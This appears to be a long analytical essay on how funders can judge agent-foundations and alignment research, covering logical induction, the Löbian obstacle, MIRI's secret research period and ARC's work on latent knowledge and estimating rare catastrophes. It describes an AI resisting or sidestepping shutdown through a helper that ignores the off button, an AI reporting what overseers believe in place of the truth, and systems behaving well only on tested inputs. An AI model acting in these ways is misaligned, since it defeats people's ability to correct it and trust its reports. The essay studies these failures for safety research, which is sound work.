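A correct theorem can fail to make AI safer because its definitions miss the concept people care about, because real systems do not meet its assumptions, or because nobody can use the result.

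The strongest evidence of progress in logical induction is its definitions. A single condition gives most of the properties that earlier writers wanted from good reasoning about mathematics, so it probably captures something real about such reasoning. But a language model is not a logical inductor, and nothing in the paper implies that it will come to behave like one.

The researchers hope to use the result indirectly. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, says that practical systems will rely on approximations, and that scientists can more easily make these reliable if they can relate them to an ideal algorithm known to behave well. The 2016 paper had already suggested starting with a narrow subject and a small collection of simple traders, finding approximate prices by standard machine learning methods, and seeing whether the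 system learns to respect logical patterns. This experiment would be a good milestone because it could fail and needs no better AI than existed in 2016.

### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's work on reflective reasoning started from a negative theorem. An AI system that acts only when it has proved an action safe might try to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. If the two use the same logic, the system must prove that if it can prove a claim, the claim is true.

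Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, makes this impossible for any consistent system of ordinary strength. Such a system can prove "if I can prove this claim, it is true" only for claims it can already prove. It therefore can't endorse its own proofs in general, or those of a successor that reasons as it does. It can endorse a successor with a weaker logic, which can endorse a still weaker one, and so on. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

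The argument is about whether proof is a good model of trust, since the mathematics is not in dispute. In 2016, one of Open Philanthropy's advisors thought the obstacle probably disappears for a system that reasons with probabilities and judges its own reliability by the same kinds of evidence people use. Soares agreed with most of this and added that people more or less manage to trust themselves. He saw formalizing such intuitions as one of MIRI's goals.

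Logical induction made some progress toward that. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, roughly, if a logical inductor learns that it will later give a claim more than 80% probability, it gives the claim at least 80% now. The result is only approximate because self-referential claims would break an exact version. The slight imprecision in the inductor's information about its future probabilities is enough to avoid the paradox.

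MIRI saw this theorem as progress on a problem that had looked impossible in logic. A skeptic could say that it confirmed what the advisor already suspected, that the obstacle came from modeling trust as proof. I think both are right, so the theorem is good evidence of progress but weak evidence of relevance. It also covers only a reasoner's trust in its own later beliefs. Approving a successor that has a different design and acts in the world is a further problem, and MIRI left unpublished at least one later result on agents that approve their successors.

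Another advisor asked why MIRI didn't just add axioms so that the first system trusts the second, the second trusts the third, and so on for as many generations as anyone needs. Soares accepted that this helps in a sense, but he thought it didn't address the underlying problem. MIRI was asking what good reasoning about oneself consists of, not planning to run such a system, and the failure in logic was "insight into the underlying ailment". He also rejected the idea that real systems escape the problem because they use rules of thumb. If a rule of thumb approximates a method that wouldn't work, he argued, the approximation probably won't work well either.

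Attempts to apply the ideas went slowly. The outside reviewer who praised the paper on reflection in HOL, a logic for checking proofs by computer, noted that it included no test of a self-updating program. The follow-on project hit so many practical problems that the researchers had to develop HOL itself first.

Löb's theorem has also been useful for studying cooperation between programs. If two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates when it can prove that the other will, Löb's theorem implies that both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. MIRI's Andrew Critch showed in 2016 that a version of this works for programs that have limited computing time and are not copies of each other, and an opponent can't exploit them by refusing to cooperate.

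### An off switch that failed

Utility indifference was meant to make an AI system let people switch it off. A system that pursues a goal usually has a reason to resist this, because it can't finish its work once it is off. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed adjusting the system's goal so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone presses the off button. Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong analyzed the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015).

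Suppose a robot scores 100 for finishing its work and 0 for shutting down, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press the button. It expects a score of 90, so it can gain 10 points by jamming the button. The fix is a bonus that the robot receives only if someone presses the button, equal to the score it loses by shutting down. Write p for the chance of a press, W for the score it expects if nobody presses and S for the score it expects if somebody does. The bonus is W − S, and the robot's expected score is

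p × (S + W − S) + (1 − p) × W = W.

The probability of a button press no longer appears in the result, so the robot gains nothing by jamming the button or pressing it. The algebra is correct and proves exactly the claim made in the proposal.

It also shows a flaw in the proposal, which is that the robot plans as if nobody will ever press the button, since p no longer matters. Suppose the robot needs to build a helper, and making the helper obey the button lowers the robot's expected score from 100 points to 99. The robot will build a helper that ignores the button. When someone presses the button, the robot shuts down but the helper keeps working.

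The definition failed because a system can have no incentive to interfere with its shutdown button and still be unsafe to switch off. The two properties are easy to confuse until someone writes them down. The 2015 paper also required the system to pass its shutdown behavior on to whatever it builds, and the proposal did not meet that requirement. Because the proposal was simple, the failure was easy to find, and later researchers have a clearer idea of what an off switch has to do. A funder who counted only successful theorems would have missed this progress.

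### A world too big to model

A standard guarantee in learning theory is that a Bayesian reasoner will eventually predict well if the true description of the world is among the hypotheses it considers. No real agent meets this condition, because the world is larger than the agent and contains it. Kosoy, whose draft on optimal predictors had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers, has been working with Alexander Appel since about 2020 on an alternative called infra-Bayesianism.

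In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, the hypothesis that every second digit of a sequence is 0 leaves the other digits open, and the agent does not have to guess how they behave. The agent picks the course of action with the best worst-case expected outcome across the set. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can learn to do at least as well as that worst case, however complicated the rest of the world is.

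This narrows the gap between a theorem's assumptions and real agents, since a true partial description is much easier to find than a complete one. But it relies on a debatable definition of good decisions. Suppose someone offers a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. If the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%, its worst expected outcome is 0.4 × $10 − 0.6 × $1 = $3.40, and it takes the bet. If it knows nothing about the coin, the worst case is a certain loss of $1, and it refuses. Most people would probably take the bet anyway. Kosoy can answer that an agent with good hypotheses would seldom know so little, but then a lot depends on which hypotheses the designers supply.

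AI companies don't train their models this way. Infra-Bayesianism also uses enough advanced mathematics that few people outside the program can judge its theorems. It is harder for a funder to assess than logical induction because, although the assumption it removes is a bad one, there is no similar list of older targets to check its results against.

### Must capable agents contain a model of the world?

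Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved theorems that are supposed to apply to any capable agent, whatever its design. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that keeps making good decisions across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a description of which things influence which. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. That fits a system that labels images, but it excludes most of what people usually call agents.

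In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues dropped this restriction. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, always sees which state it is in, and pursues goals made of up to n steps. They proved that if the agent's chance of success on such goals is close enough to the best possible, anyone who can watch its choices can work out how the environment responds to its actions.

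The proof works by offering the agent carefully chosen alternatives. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) uses a simple version. Suppose pulling a lever releases a red ball 73% of the time. The agent gets nine pulls, and before starting it must choose between two goals, such as exactly six red balls or exactly seven. A perfect agent picks the likelier goal, so it prefers seven to both six and eight. Because its preference changes at seven, an observer estimates the chance of a red ball as (7 + 0.5)/(9 + 1) = 75%. The estimate gets more precise with more pulls.

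Richens and colleagues also give a limit on the error. For an event with probability 50%, the estimate is within about 10 percentage points if the agent's chance of success on goals of up to 50 steps is at least 96% of the best possible. Lu and colleagues lower the limit to about 2 points for events on which the agent meets that standard.

Neither result guarantees much about rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, Richens and colleagues' formula allows an error of about 0.65 percentage points, more than six times the probability itself. They point out that an imperfect agent need not have learned about such events at all. This matters for safety because many of the outcomes people most want to predict are rare.

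Here "contains a world model" means only that the agent's choices contain the information. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses a model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. Still, their definition is a big improvement on the one in the "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. That theorem is correct, but its "model" could be a rule that takes the same action in every state. Its definitions therefore don't support the conclusion people often draw from its title, that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it.

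The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. Lu and colleagues prove that any imperfect agent that decides using only its current state will fall below any given standard on some long enough goal. Richens and colleagues had already seen something similar in experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, where every agent they trained did as badly as possible on some goals. Their method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The proof also needs good performance on only n particular goals. A 2026 follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment.

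Further theorems and experiments have narrowed the gap between the assumptions and real agents, but it is less clear that anyone can use the result to make AI safer. Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract a world model from a capable agent they don't understand, then use it to check the agent's plans. But even their small environment has up to 2,000 possible transitions between states, and a method that queries the agent about them one at a time will not scale to the real world. The certificate in Lu and colleagues' method requires the true probability as an input, so it can only confirm that an agent has learned something people already know. Meanwhile, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to build world models that make AI agents more capable.

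### Do usable results look simple?

Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has claimed that the results usable in a safe AI will look simple, so a hard proof may be a sign that researchers are still confused. If he is right, some of the 2016 reviewers were looking for the wrong thing when they asked how long a graduate student would need to derive a result.

This view has some merit. The definition of a logical inductor fits in one sentence, and it replaced two earlier methods that did not work together. Soares wrote that MIRI's most interesting findings came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". The idea behind the world-model theorem is also simple, as the lever example shows. In each case, the hard part was finding the right thing to define.

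But utility indifference was a very simple proposal, and it did not work. Its simplicity made the mistake easier to find but was not evidence that the proposal was right.

A hard proof doesn't always come from confusion either. The engineers who proved that the core of the seL4 operating system does what its specification says needed about 20 person-years. The claim is easy to state, but the proof was long because it had to cover thousands of lines of code. The 2016 paper that most impressed its outside reviewer, on reflection in HOL, was difficult for similar reasons. *Logical Induction* runs to more than 120 pages, mostly proofs. Yudkowsky's claim therefore seems more plausible for definitions than for proofs. Researchers who need a page of special conditions to define "trust" or "shutdown" may well not understand the concept yet, but a long proof of a clear statement is no reason to worry.

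The claim is also risky for a research program to rely on, because papers about simple ideas look easy to reviewers whether or not the ideas are important. A funder therefore learns very little from an unimpressed reviewer. Evidence that people outside the program have used a simple result would help, and this is close to what Dewey asked for in 2017, when he wanted to see a theory of ideal reasoning explain or fix a problem in a real AI system.

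### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, a new theorem showed at least that a capable person had thought it worth weeks or months of work. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, October 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). It therefore made headway on about one in eleven.

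This changes what a funder can learn from a theorem. In the earlier example of 2,000 research programs, reaching a demanding milestone raised a program's chance of success from 5% to 34%. Now suppose the milestone is to prove a certain theorem, and AI can prove it for almost anyone who states it clearly. The milestone is then easy and does little to separate good programs from bad ones, so reaching it might raise the chance only to about 7%.

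Checking proofs has become easier too. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer can check. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. It would have rejected the proof in MIRI's first version of the 2016 paper on late-arriving answers, which assumed a step that needed proof. Open Philanthropy could then have asked its reviewers to focus on other questions.

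Any proof checker would accept the algebra of utility indifference. Computers can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition of "safe to switch off", but people still have to decide whether the definition is any good. As checking proofs gets easier, reviewers should give more of their attention to the definitions and assumptions, which are also what they disagree about most.

The best-known AI proofs of autumn 2026 settled questions that mathematicians had stated precisely long before. Agent foundations has few such questions, because much of the work is finding out what to ask. One alignment question precise enough to give to an AI system is the no-coincidence conjecture of the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research nonprofit.

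Proofs that are easy to produce could still help the field a good deal. Researchers could ask AI systems to look for cases where a proposed definition fails, as utility indifference does in the helper robot example, and get results in days. A funder could then set a different kind of milestone, such as a definition of a safe off switch that survives a month of automated attempts to break it. Failure to prove a clear conjecture would also be more informative than it was in 2016. A program might have failed then because it had too few mathematicians, but that explanation is now much less plausible.

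## Judging unpublished work: MIRI from 2017 to 2020

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private, so for two years donors had to judge its largest project without seeing the results. In December 2020 MIRI's leaders stopped making that project their main effort. They had written about it every year in between, so readers can compare what MIRI told donors with how the project turned out.

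### Becoming less confused

MIRI started the project in 2017 and explained it in the 2018 post that announced the new policy. Several staff wrote the post, which appeared under Nate Soares's name. The project's aim was deconfusion, which MIRI (2018) described as becoming able to think about a topic without "accidentally spouting nonsense".

Soares used infinity as his example. A child may accept that 8 plus infinity is still infinity, then subtract infinity from both sides and find that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were not much less confused. Georg Cantor and others later worked out concepts that avoid such confusion and that an ordinary student can now learn. On this view, logical induction mattered because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims.

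This kind of progress is hard to show to a funder. Soares admitted that once someone states the less confused idea, it usually sounds obviously true. He also apologized for his academic papers, which he thought explained poorly what he had been confused about.

The 2017 project pursued deconfusion by writing software. AI companies mostly create models by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers a little at a time to improve its output, so nobody designs the resulting computation. Soares, Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein wanted a different foundation that would be as widely useful but that people could understand from the start. They also wanted to find out which parts of thinking could be made transparent, and to run experiments on alignment problems deeper than any yet written in code. They did not expect to compete with deep learning, and Soares wrote that their methods would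 not be recognizing cat pictures any time soon.

The evidence of progress would therefore be mostly abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. Soares said MIRI had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress", so its researchers had something like milestones in mind, but MIRI did not tell donors what they were.

### The nondisclosure policy

MIRI called the new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organization unless someone decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

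One reason was speed. MIRI thought time was short, and explaining half-formed ideas to strangers is slow. Soares compared the work to Michael Faraday's notebooks, which held hundreds of pages of observations about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Soares also kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood why it had written them, so he doubted that readers lost much when MIRI didn't publish. He added that it is easier to concentrate without wondering how the work will look to others.

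MIRI also worried that publishing its research might help people build more capable AI. Soares compared two kinds of work. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't go unnoticed. It makes calculations safer but no faster, so its inventor could publish it without worry. Probability theory can't sort pictures by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning, which can. If deconfusion turned out to resemble probability theory, publishing it might do harm, and MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two it would resemble. Soares conceded that this mattered less if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, since MIRI's ideas would then have little time to influence anyone.

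The last reason was about the researchers' own thinking. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas that might be dangerous. When MIRI held retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely. The effect is plausible, though these reports are the only evidence for it. This reason is also the hardest to reconcile with letting an outsider see the work, since a group that only wanted to save time could still spare a day for one trusted reader.

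MIRI also listed the drawbacks. Recruiting and assessing researchers would be harder, MIRI would get less feedback, and it would help other researchers less. Donors would also find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting. MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but it expected that most of the other costs, including the one to donors, would "probably be paid in full".

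MIRI needed donors less than before, which Soares named as one reason the policy had become workable. Open Philanthropy had made its $3.75 million grant in October 2017, and that December's public appeal passed its third and final target, as MIRI (2017) reported. Unfortunately, this means that a group can most easily stop explaining its work when it has the most money to account for.

### The donor's dilemma

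One reviewer, who works in finance, had compared AI safety groups for donors every year since 2016, mostly by weighing each group's research against its budget. In December 2018, the reviewer counted MIRI's output for the year as essentially nothing apart from a few essays and some joint papers.

The reviewer saw no good answer for donors. Funding people because they say their work is important and must be secret will eventually mean funding charlatans, but refusing to do so gives researchers a reason to publish dangerous ideas to get funding. The reviewer thought MIRI was exactly the kind of group that might need secrecy, but could easily think of less flattering explanations for its silence. MIRI might have failed to produce anything publishable, or its staff might be enjoying the belief that they had exciting secrets. They seemed intelligent, but other talented groups have spent years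 on pointless work in isolation.

When the reviewer repeated the argument a year later, a supporter of MIRI replied that secrecy had changed less than it seemed, because hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work even when it was public. According to the supporter, academics and companies had taken no interest, and the few outsiders who engaged, including Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, mostly said they didn't see why the approach would work and were unlikely ever to prove that it wouldn't. The supporter had never relied on such checks, and trusted MIRI because its general view of AI risk was coherent and had been right early.

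Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had checked, and had made a large grant after a reviewer liked the logical induction paper. The supporter acknowledged this but had not given Open Philanthropy's opinion much weight.

The supporter is probably right about academia, which had mostly ignored MIRI. But there was an important exception. The large grant and the discovery of a gap in one of MIRI's proofs both happened because a funder could pay a stranger to read a paper. Being open to checking is an advantage even for work that nobody has checked yet, because anyone who comes to doubt it can examine it.

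### The tiling paper

The easiest claim to check in the 2018 announcement was that Soares had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem. The problem concerns an AI system that designs its successor, which designs the next one, and so on. Researchers want each system to have good reason to approve the next, and the hundredth to keep the same standards as the first, much as identical tiles can cover a floor of any size. The Löbian obstacle blocks the simplest approach, in which each system proves that its successor's reasoning is sound.

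Soares had found his solution while working mainly on the new project. He took it as a sign that separate strands of the research were connecting. The solution was also a good progress signal for outsiders, because the problem was in MIRI's published agenda and others had tried to solve it. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and warned that he was not putting much time into writing papers.

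A few days later, in its appeal for donations, MIRI (2018) called its public results of that year relatively small compared with two forthcoming papers. One, about AI systems that acquire goals of their own during training, came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. The other was the tiling paper, which MIRI (2019) still called forthcoming in its review of 2018. MIRI distinguished it from a result Sam Eisenstat had already made public, which solves a version of the problem for agents who are uncertain about logic. But the tiling paper is missing from MIRI's lists of notable work in December 2019 and December 2020, and it seems never to have appeared.

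What should a donor have concluded from that? Imagine 100 claims like this one, of which 80 are sound. Soares had said that he was neglecting papers, so perhaps 60% of the sound results would still be unpublished after two years, against 95% of the unsound ones. That leaves 48 sound and 19 unsound results without a paper, and the chance that an unpublished result is sound is

48 / (48 + 19) ≈ 72%.

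Two years of silence would lower the donor's confidence only from 80% to 72%. If the group normally published nine out of ten sound results, only 8 sound ones would be unpublished, alongside the same 19 unsound ones, and the donor's confidence would drop to about 30%. The percentages are invented, but they show that once a group has said it won't publish much, outsiders can infer very little from its failure to publish. The result may also have been correct but less useful than Soares had hoped, as the supporter suggested.

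### What donors heard, year by year

Without papers, donors had to go by what MIRI wrote about itself. Its tone became more cautious each year, while its spending roughly doubled.

| When | What MIRI wrote about the private research | MIRI's total spending |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Nobody on the team expected it to die soon, and some hoped it would lead to an attack on every basic alignment problem | $3.75 million in 2018 |
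| 2019, looking back on 2018 | Progress "steady and significant", but a good deal slower than MIRI would like | |
| December 2019 | "Steady progress", slower than expected, with more exciting results likely "before too long" | About $6 million in 2019 |
| December 2020 | The project had "largely failed" | Slightly over $7.4 million in 2020 |

The spending covers everything that MIRI did, including workshops and a new office.

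MIRI came closer to a test in 2018, but only of its public work. Scott Garrabrant, who led its agent foundations research, had predicted how much progress it would make that year in each of five areas, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest. He forecast 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. After the year ended, he gave 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2, so the work met his forecast in two areas and fell short in three. MIRI warned against treating the scores as a measure of its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant expected. It then stopped making such predictions, since it could not foresee what it would disclose.

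Hiring was the target outsiders could follow most easily. At the end of 2017 MIRI set out to add about ten research staff in two years, and by December 2019 it had added eight, with a ninth on the way. The hiring was a success, but it showed only that MIRI could attract people.

The first real warning came in December 2019, when MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as feeling a little less confused every week. For example, researchers would notice that order theory, a branch of mathematics, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But he was disappointed by the slow pace and had expected more exciting results by then. A donor who read this carefully had reason to lower their estimate of the project's chances a year before it ended. A much lower estimate would have been hard to justify, because Soares also wrote that years can pass between sizeable results in research like this,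 and that he thought the team was on a productive track.

Small donors were already giving less. The 2018 appeal had raised $951,000. The 2019 appeal had a goal of $1 million but raised $601,120, more than a third less than the year before, according to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). The secrecy may have put off some donors, as MIRI had predicted. Others may have thought MIRI no longer needed their money, since large funders were still giving. Open Philanthropy gave $1.4 million in 2018, committed more in 2019 and gave $4.38 million in 2020, the year MIRI changed course.

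In MIRI's December 2020 update (MIRI, 2020), Soares wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep their main efforts on it. Work had gone too slowly, given how soon they thought advanced AI might arrive. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Many at MIRI still had some hope in the theory, so while some staff left, others stayed to try to rescue parts of the work. The finance reviewer had already published that year's guide, which commented that the policy made MIRI very difficult to evaluate, and had to add the news afterward.

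Nothing suggests that the staff were idle or dishonest, so it would be unfair to conclude that donors had been fooled. A funder who expects nine bets in ten to fail should not be shocked when one does. The reviewer's other two worries were more justified, because the private research had produced few results that excited even MIRI, and its leaders had been too hopeful about what was coming. No outsider could have known in 2019 that the project would fail, because even MIRI's leaders did not know.

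The secrecy also made MIRI's failure less useful to other researchers. When utility indifference failed as an off switch, they could see exactly where it went wrong. After 2020 they knew that MIRI had tried to build a more understandable alternative to gradient descent and had lost hope, but not which idea had failed.

### Ways to judge hidden research

The finance reviewer suggested that major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else. Open Philanthropy had already done something similar in 2016, when Christiano and Dewey reviewed the logical induction result in confidence. Confidential review is probably the best method available, but it requires a reviewer who understands the work and has no stake in it. Such reviewers were hard to find for MIRI's research even when the papers were public.

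A track record is easier to use. MIRI spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, which turned out to be a real result. That is a reason to believe that its later secrets were real results too. It is much weaker evidence that a team with a record in mathematics, and many new engineers, could build a new foundation for AI in software, and the record gets older with each year of silence.

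MIRI could have made sealed predictions using a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different document. In 2018, Soares could have written down what he expected the project to achieve by 2020 and published only the string. If he had released the document two years later, anyone could have confirmed that it was the original. This would have answered the objection that made MIRI give up Garrabrant's forecasts, because a sealed prediction can cover private work. A group could cheat by sealing five incompatible predictions and opening only the one that came true, so it would have to say how many it had sealed and promise to open them all. Somebody would still have to judge whether the predicted results had arrived, and if the results remained secret, that would again require a trusted reader.

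Publishing after a delay would let outsiders check the work eventually. MIRI kept this option open, though Soares thought the delays might have to be very long. But by default MIRI published nothing unless someone made a case for it, and people who have moved on to other projects rarely do that. The finance reviewer knew of one idea that MIRI had decided to withhold in 2010 and might since have forgotten. A rule that results come out after three years unless someone objects would have worked better for donors, though it would not have helped them decide whether to give in 2019.

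The finance reviewer gave little weight to MIRI's admission that 2019 had gone slowly, reasoning that such admissions mostly reflect how inclined a group is to sell itself. The supporter thought a somewhat negative report in the middle of an appeal for money was more believable than a cheerful one. Without that report, the supporter would have worried about learning five years later that MIRI had long thought the research was doomed.

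The supporter seems to have been right about MIRI's honesty, since its leaders announced the failure within a year, without being asked. But in the same honest report Soares had forecast better results before long. A donor can learn from candid reports what the researchers believe, but in a project like this those beliefs can be wrong for years.

### A secret that others could confirm

Unpublished work can be much easier to judge than MIRI's was. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they are not publishing their methods. Although this was security research rather than alignment research, the companies had a stronger form of MIRI's reason for secrecy, because attackers could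 use the methods immediately.

Outsiders had grounds to believe it even before the statement. On December 2 the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the next day that the discovery was "new" and "valid". Whitehouse would not say which algorithms it affected. The British agency had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels, so the two confirmations may not be fully independent. In response to the findings, the companies have also moved their own switch to newer cryptography forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, an expensive step they would be unlikely to take for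 a discovery they doubted.

Anthropic also had recent results that outsiders could examine. In July it had published two attacks found with its Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes them as posing no current danger to systems in use. One significantly weakens HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other is a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how checking the two attacks differs. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler speedup. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to make sure that the theorem states the right thing.

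Withholding the details had a downside here too. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the companies spoke.

Most of MIRI's private work could not have been confirmed in this way. A government cryptographer can test whether an attack works regardless of how its inventor thinks, but no comparable test shows that Soares had become less confused about optimization. The tiling result, however, was a mathematical claim, so MIRI could have asked a logician to read the proof in confidence, or published the theorem with a statement that a proof-checking program had accepted its proof. Donors would then have known by 2019 whether at least one of the secret results was sound.

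## The Alignment Research Center's test: predict a network better than sampling

Donors could not test MIRI's private research for themselves. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its ideas, but for years only people who had spent a long time on them could judge whether the research was making progress. In 2025 ARC adopted a goal that a computer can score.

Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers, founded ARC in 2021. At first its researchers worked almost entirely by argument. One would propose a way to train an AI system, and they would look for a counterexample, a plausible story in which a developer follows the proposal exactly and still ends up with a system that deceives people. If they found one, they changed or abandoned the proposal.

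The method is fast, and researchers can use it before advanced AI exists. But it gives lopsided evidence of progress. A good counterexample is strong evidence against a proposal, but if nobody finds one, the proposal may be sound or the researchers may lack imagination. The number of failed proposals also doesn't show how close researchers are to a working one.

### The 2022 prize

ARC's first report, from December 2021, was about eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report information it has that people can't check. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could tape a photograph of the diamond in front of a camera. The system's internal calculations have to take the photograph into account to predict correctly what the camera will show, so researchers would like to train the system to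 say whether the diamond is still there.

Researchers can train the system only on cases where people know the answer. In those cases, a system that reports the truth gets the same score as one that reports what a person watching the cameras would believe. The two differ only when the cameras mislead people, which is when the answer matters most. Researchers proposed many ways to make training favor the truthful system, such as penalizing complicated ways of answering. The usual counterexample was a case where telling the truth is more complicated than reporting what a person would believe.

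In early 2022 ARC offered cash prizes for new proposals. It received 197, awarded 32 prizes and paid out $274,000, including some smaller awards. None of the proposals solved the problem, but the prize showed that outsiders could learn the problem in a few weeks and have useful ideas about it. ARC's own researchers judged the entries by looking for counterexamples, so the prize tested the entrants more than it tested ARC's approach. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes ARC's earlier prizes as either more pedagogical than the new contest or less central to ARC's agenda.

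### Estimates without proofs

ARC's next idea was to explain a network's behavior with heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by reasoning about how it comes about, without proving the answer. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the idea in a 2022 paper, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a reason they should be related.

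One of ARC's examples is estimating the share of whole numbers below about a billion that have an even number of prime factors. If 60 out of 100 randomly sampled numbers have the property, sampling gives an estimate of 60%. A heuristic argument starts at 50%, without a reason to expect even over odd. Because the argument assumes no relationship between the numbers, the 100 checks settle only those 100 numbers and move the estimate by about a millionth of a percentage point. If the true share is far from 50%, ARC expects there to be a reason, which someone could use to improve the argument.

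ARC wanted such arguments for what it calls mechanistic anomaly detection, which Filan (2023) discussed with Xu on a podcast. If researchers could explain why a network normally behaves well, they could flag any input on which its output looks good for some other reason. In the vault example, this would mean noticing that the picture shows a diamond because of a photograph, not a real diamond. ARC also described its focus in this period as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside networks, with formal verification, which proves that programs do what they should.

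Nobody could say how good an explanation had to be to meet these aims. ARC admitted in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that it had had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

### The matching sampling principle

ARC chose random sampling as its benchmark because it is the ordinary way to estimate a network's average behavior. Suppose a developer has a detector program that outputs 1 if a model's answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average output is then the probability of a catastrophic answer. To estimate it by sampling, the developer runs N random inputs through the model and detector and averages the results. The expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the detector's output across inputs.

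ARC conjectures that a method which analyzes the network's structure can always do at least as well for the same amount of computing. To state this exactly, it splits the input into a part c, which is fixed for each question, and a part x, which varies at random. For a chatbot, c might be the opening of a conversation and x the rest. The matching sampling principle is that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the network's weights there is an explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves, such that for every N:

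- Given the weights, the explanation and c, the estimator predicts the average output over all x in about the time it takes to run the network N times.
- Its squared error, averaged over random choices of c, is no larger than the error from N samples.
- The estimator is "mechanistic".

Choosing c at random prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one question. The explanation has to help with a whole range of questions, like notes a student writes before seeing the exam.

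ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its rule of thumb is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones, an assumption the heuristic argument about prime factors avoided. The rule matters for safety because an AI system might behave well on every test input and badly elsewhere, which would fool an observer who extrapolates from samples. Without a formal definition, outsiders can measure a method's error and computing time but still cannot easily check whether it counts as mechanistic, which ARC's researchers decide.

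The principle requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling, because some behavior has no structure to exploit. If a network's output depends on 1,024 effectively random cases and there is time to check 512 of them, a mechanistic estimator will do only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling in the worst cases will easily beat it on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

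An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC also has a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains and takes about as long as the training does. If this is possible, training and explaining a model would take about twice as much computation as training it alone. ARC considers the extra computation well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

### An event with odds of one in a million

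Suppose the probability of a catastrophic answer is p = 1 in 1,000,000, and a developer wants to estimate it to within about 10%, or 0.0000001. The output is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is very nearly p. The squared error from N samples is p/N, and it needs to equal (0.1 × p)². Therefore

N = p / (0.01 × p²) = 100 / p = 100,000,000.

The developer needs 100 million runs, enough to see about 100 catastrophes. With only 10,000 runs, it will usually see none and estimate a catastrophe rate of zero.

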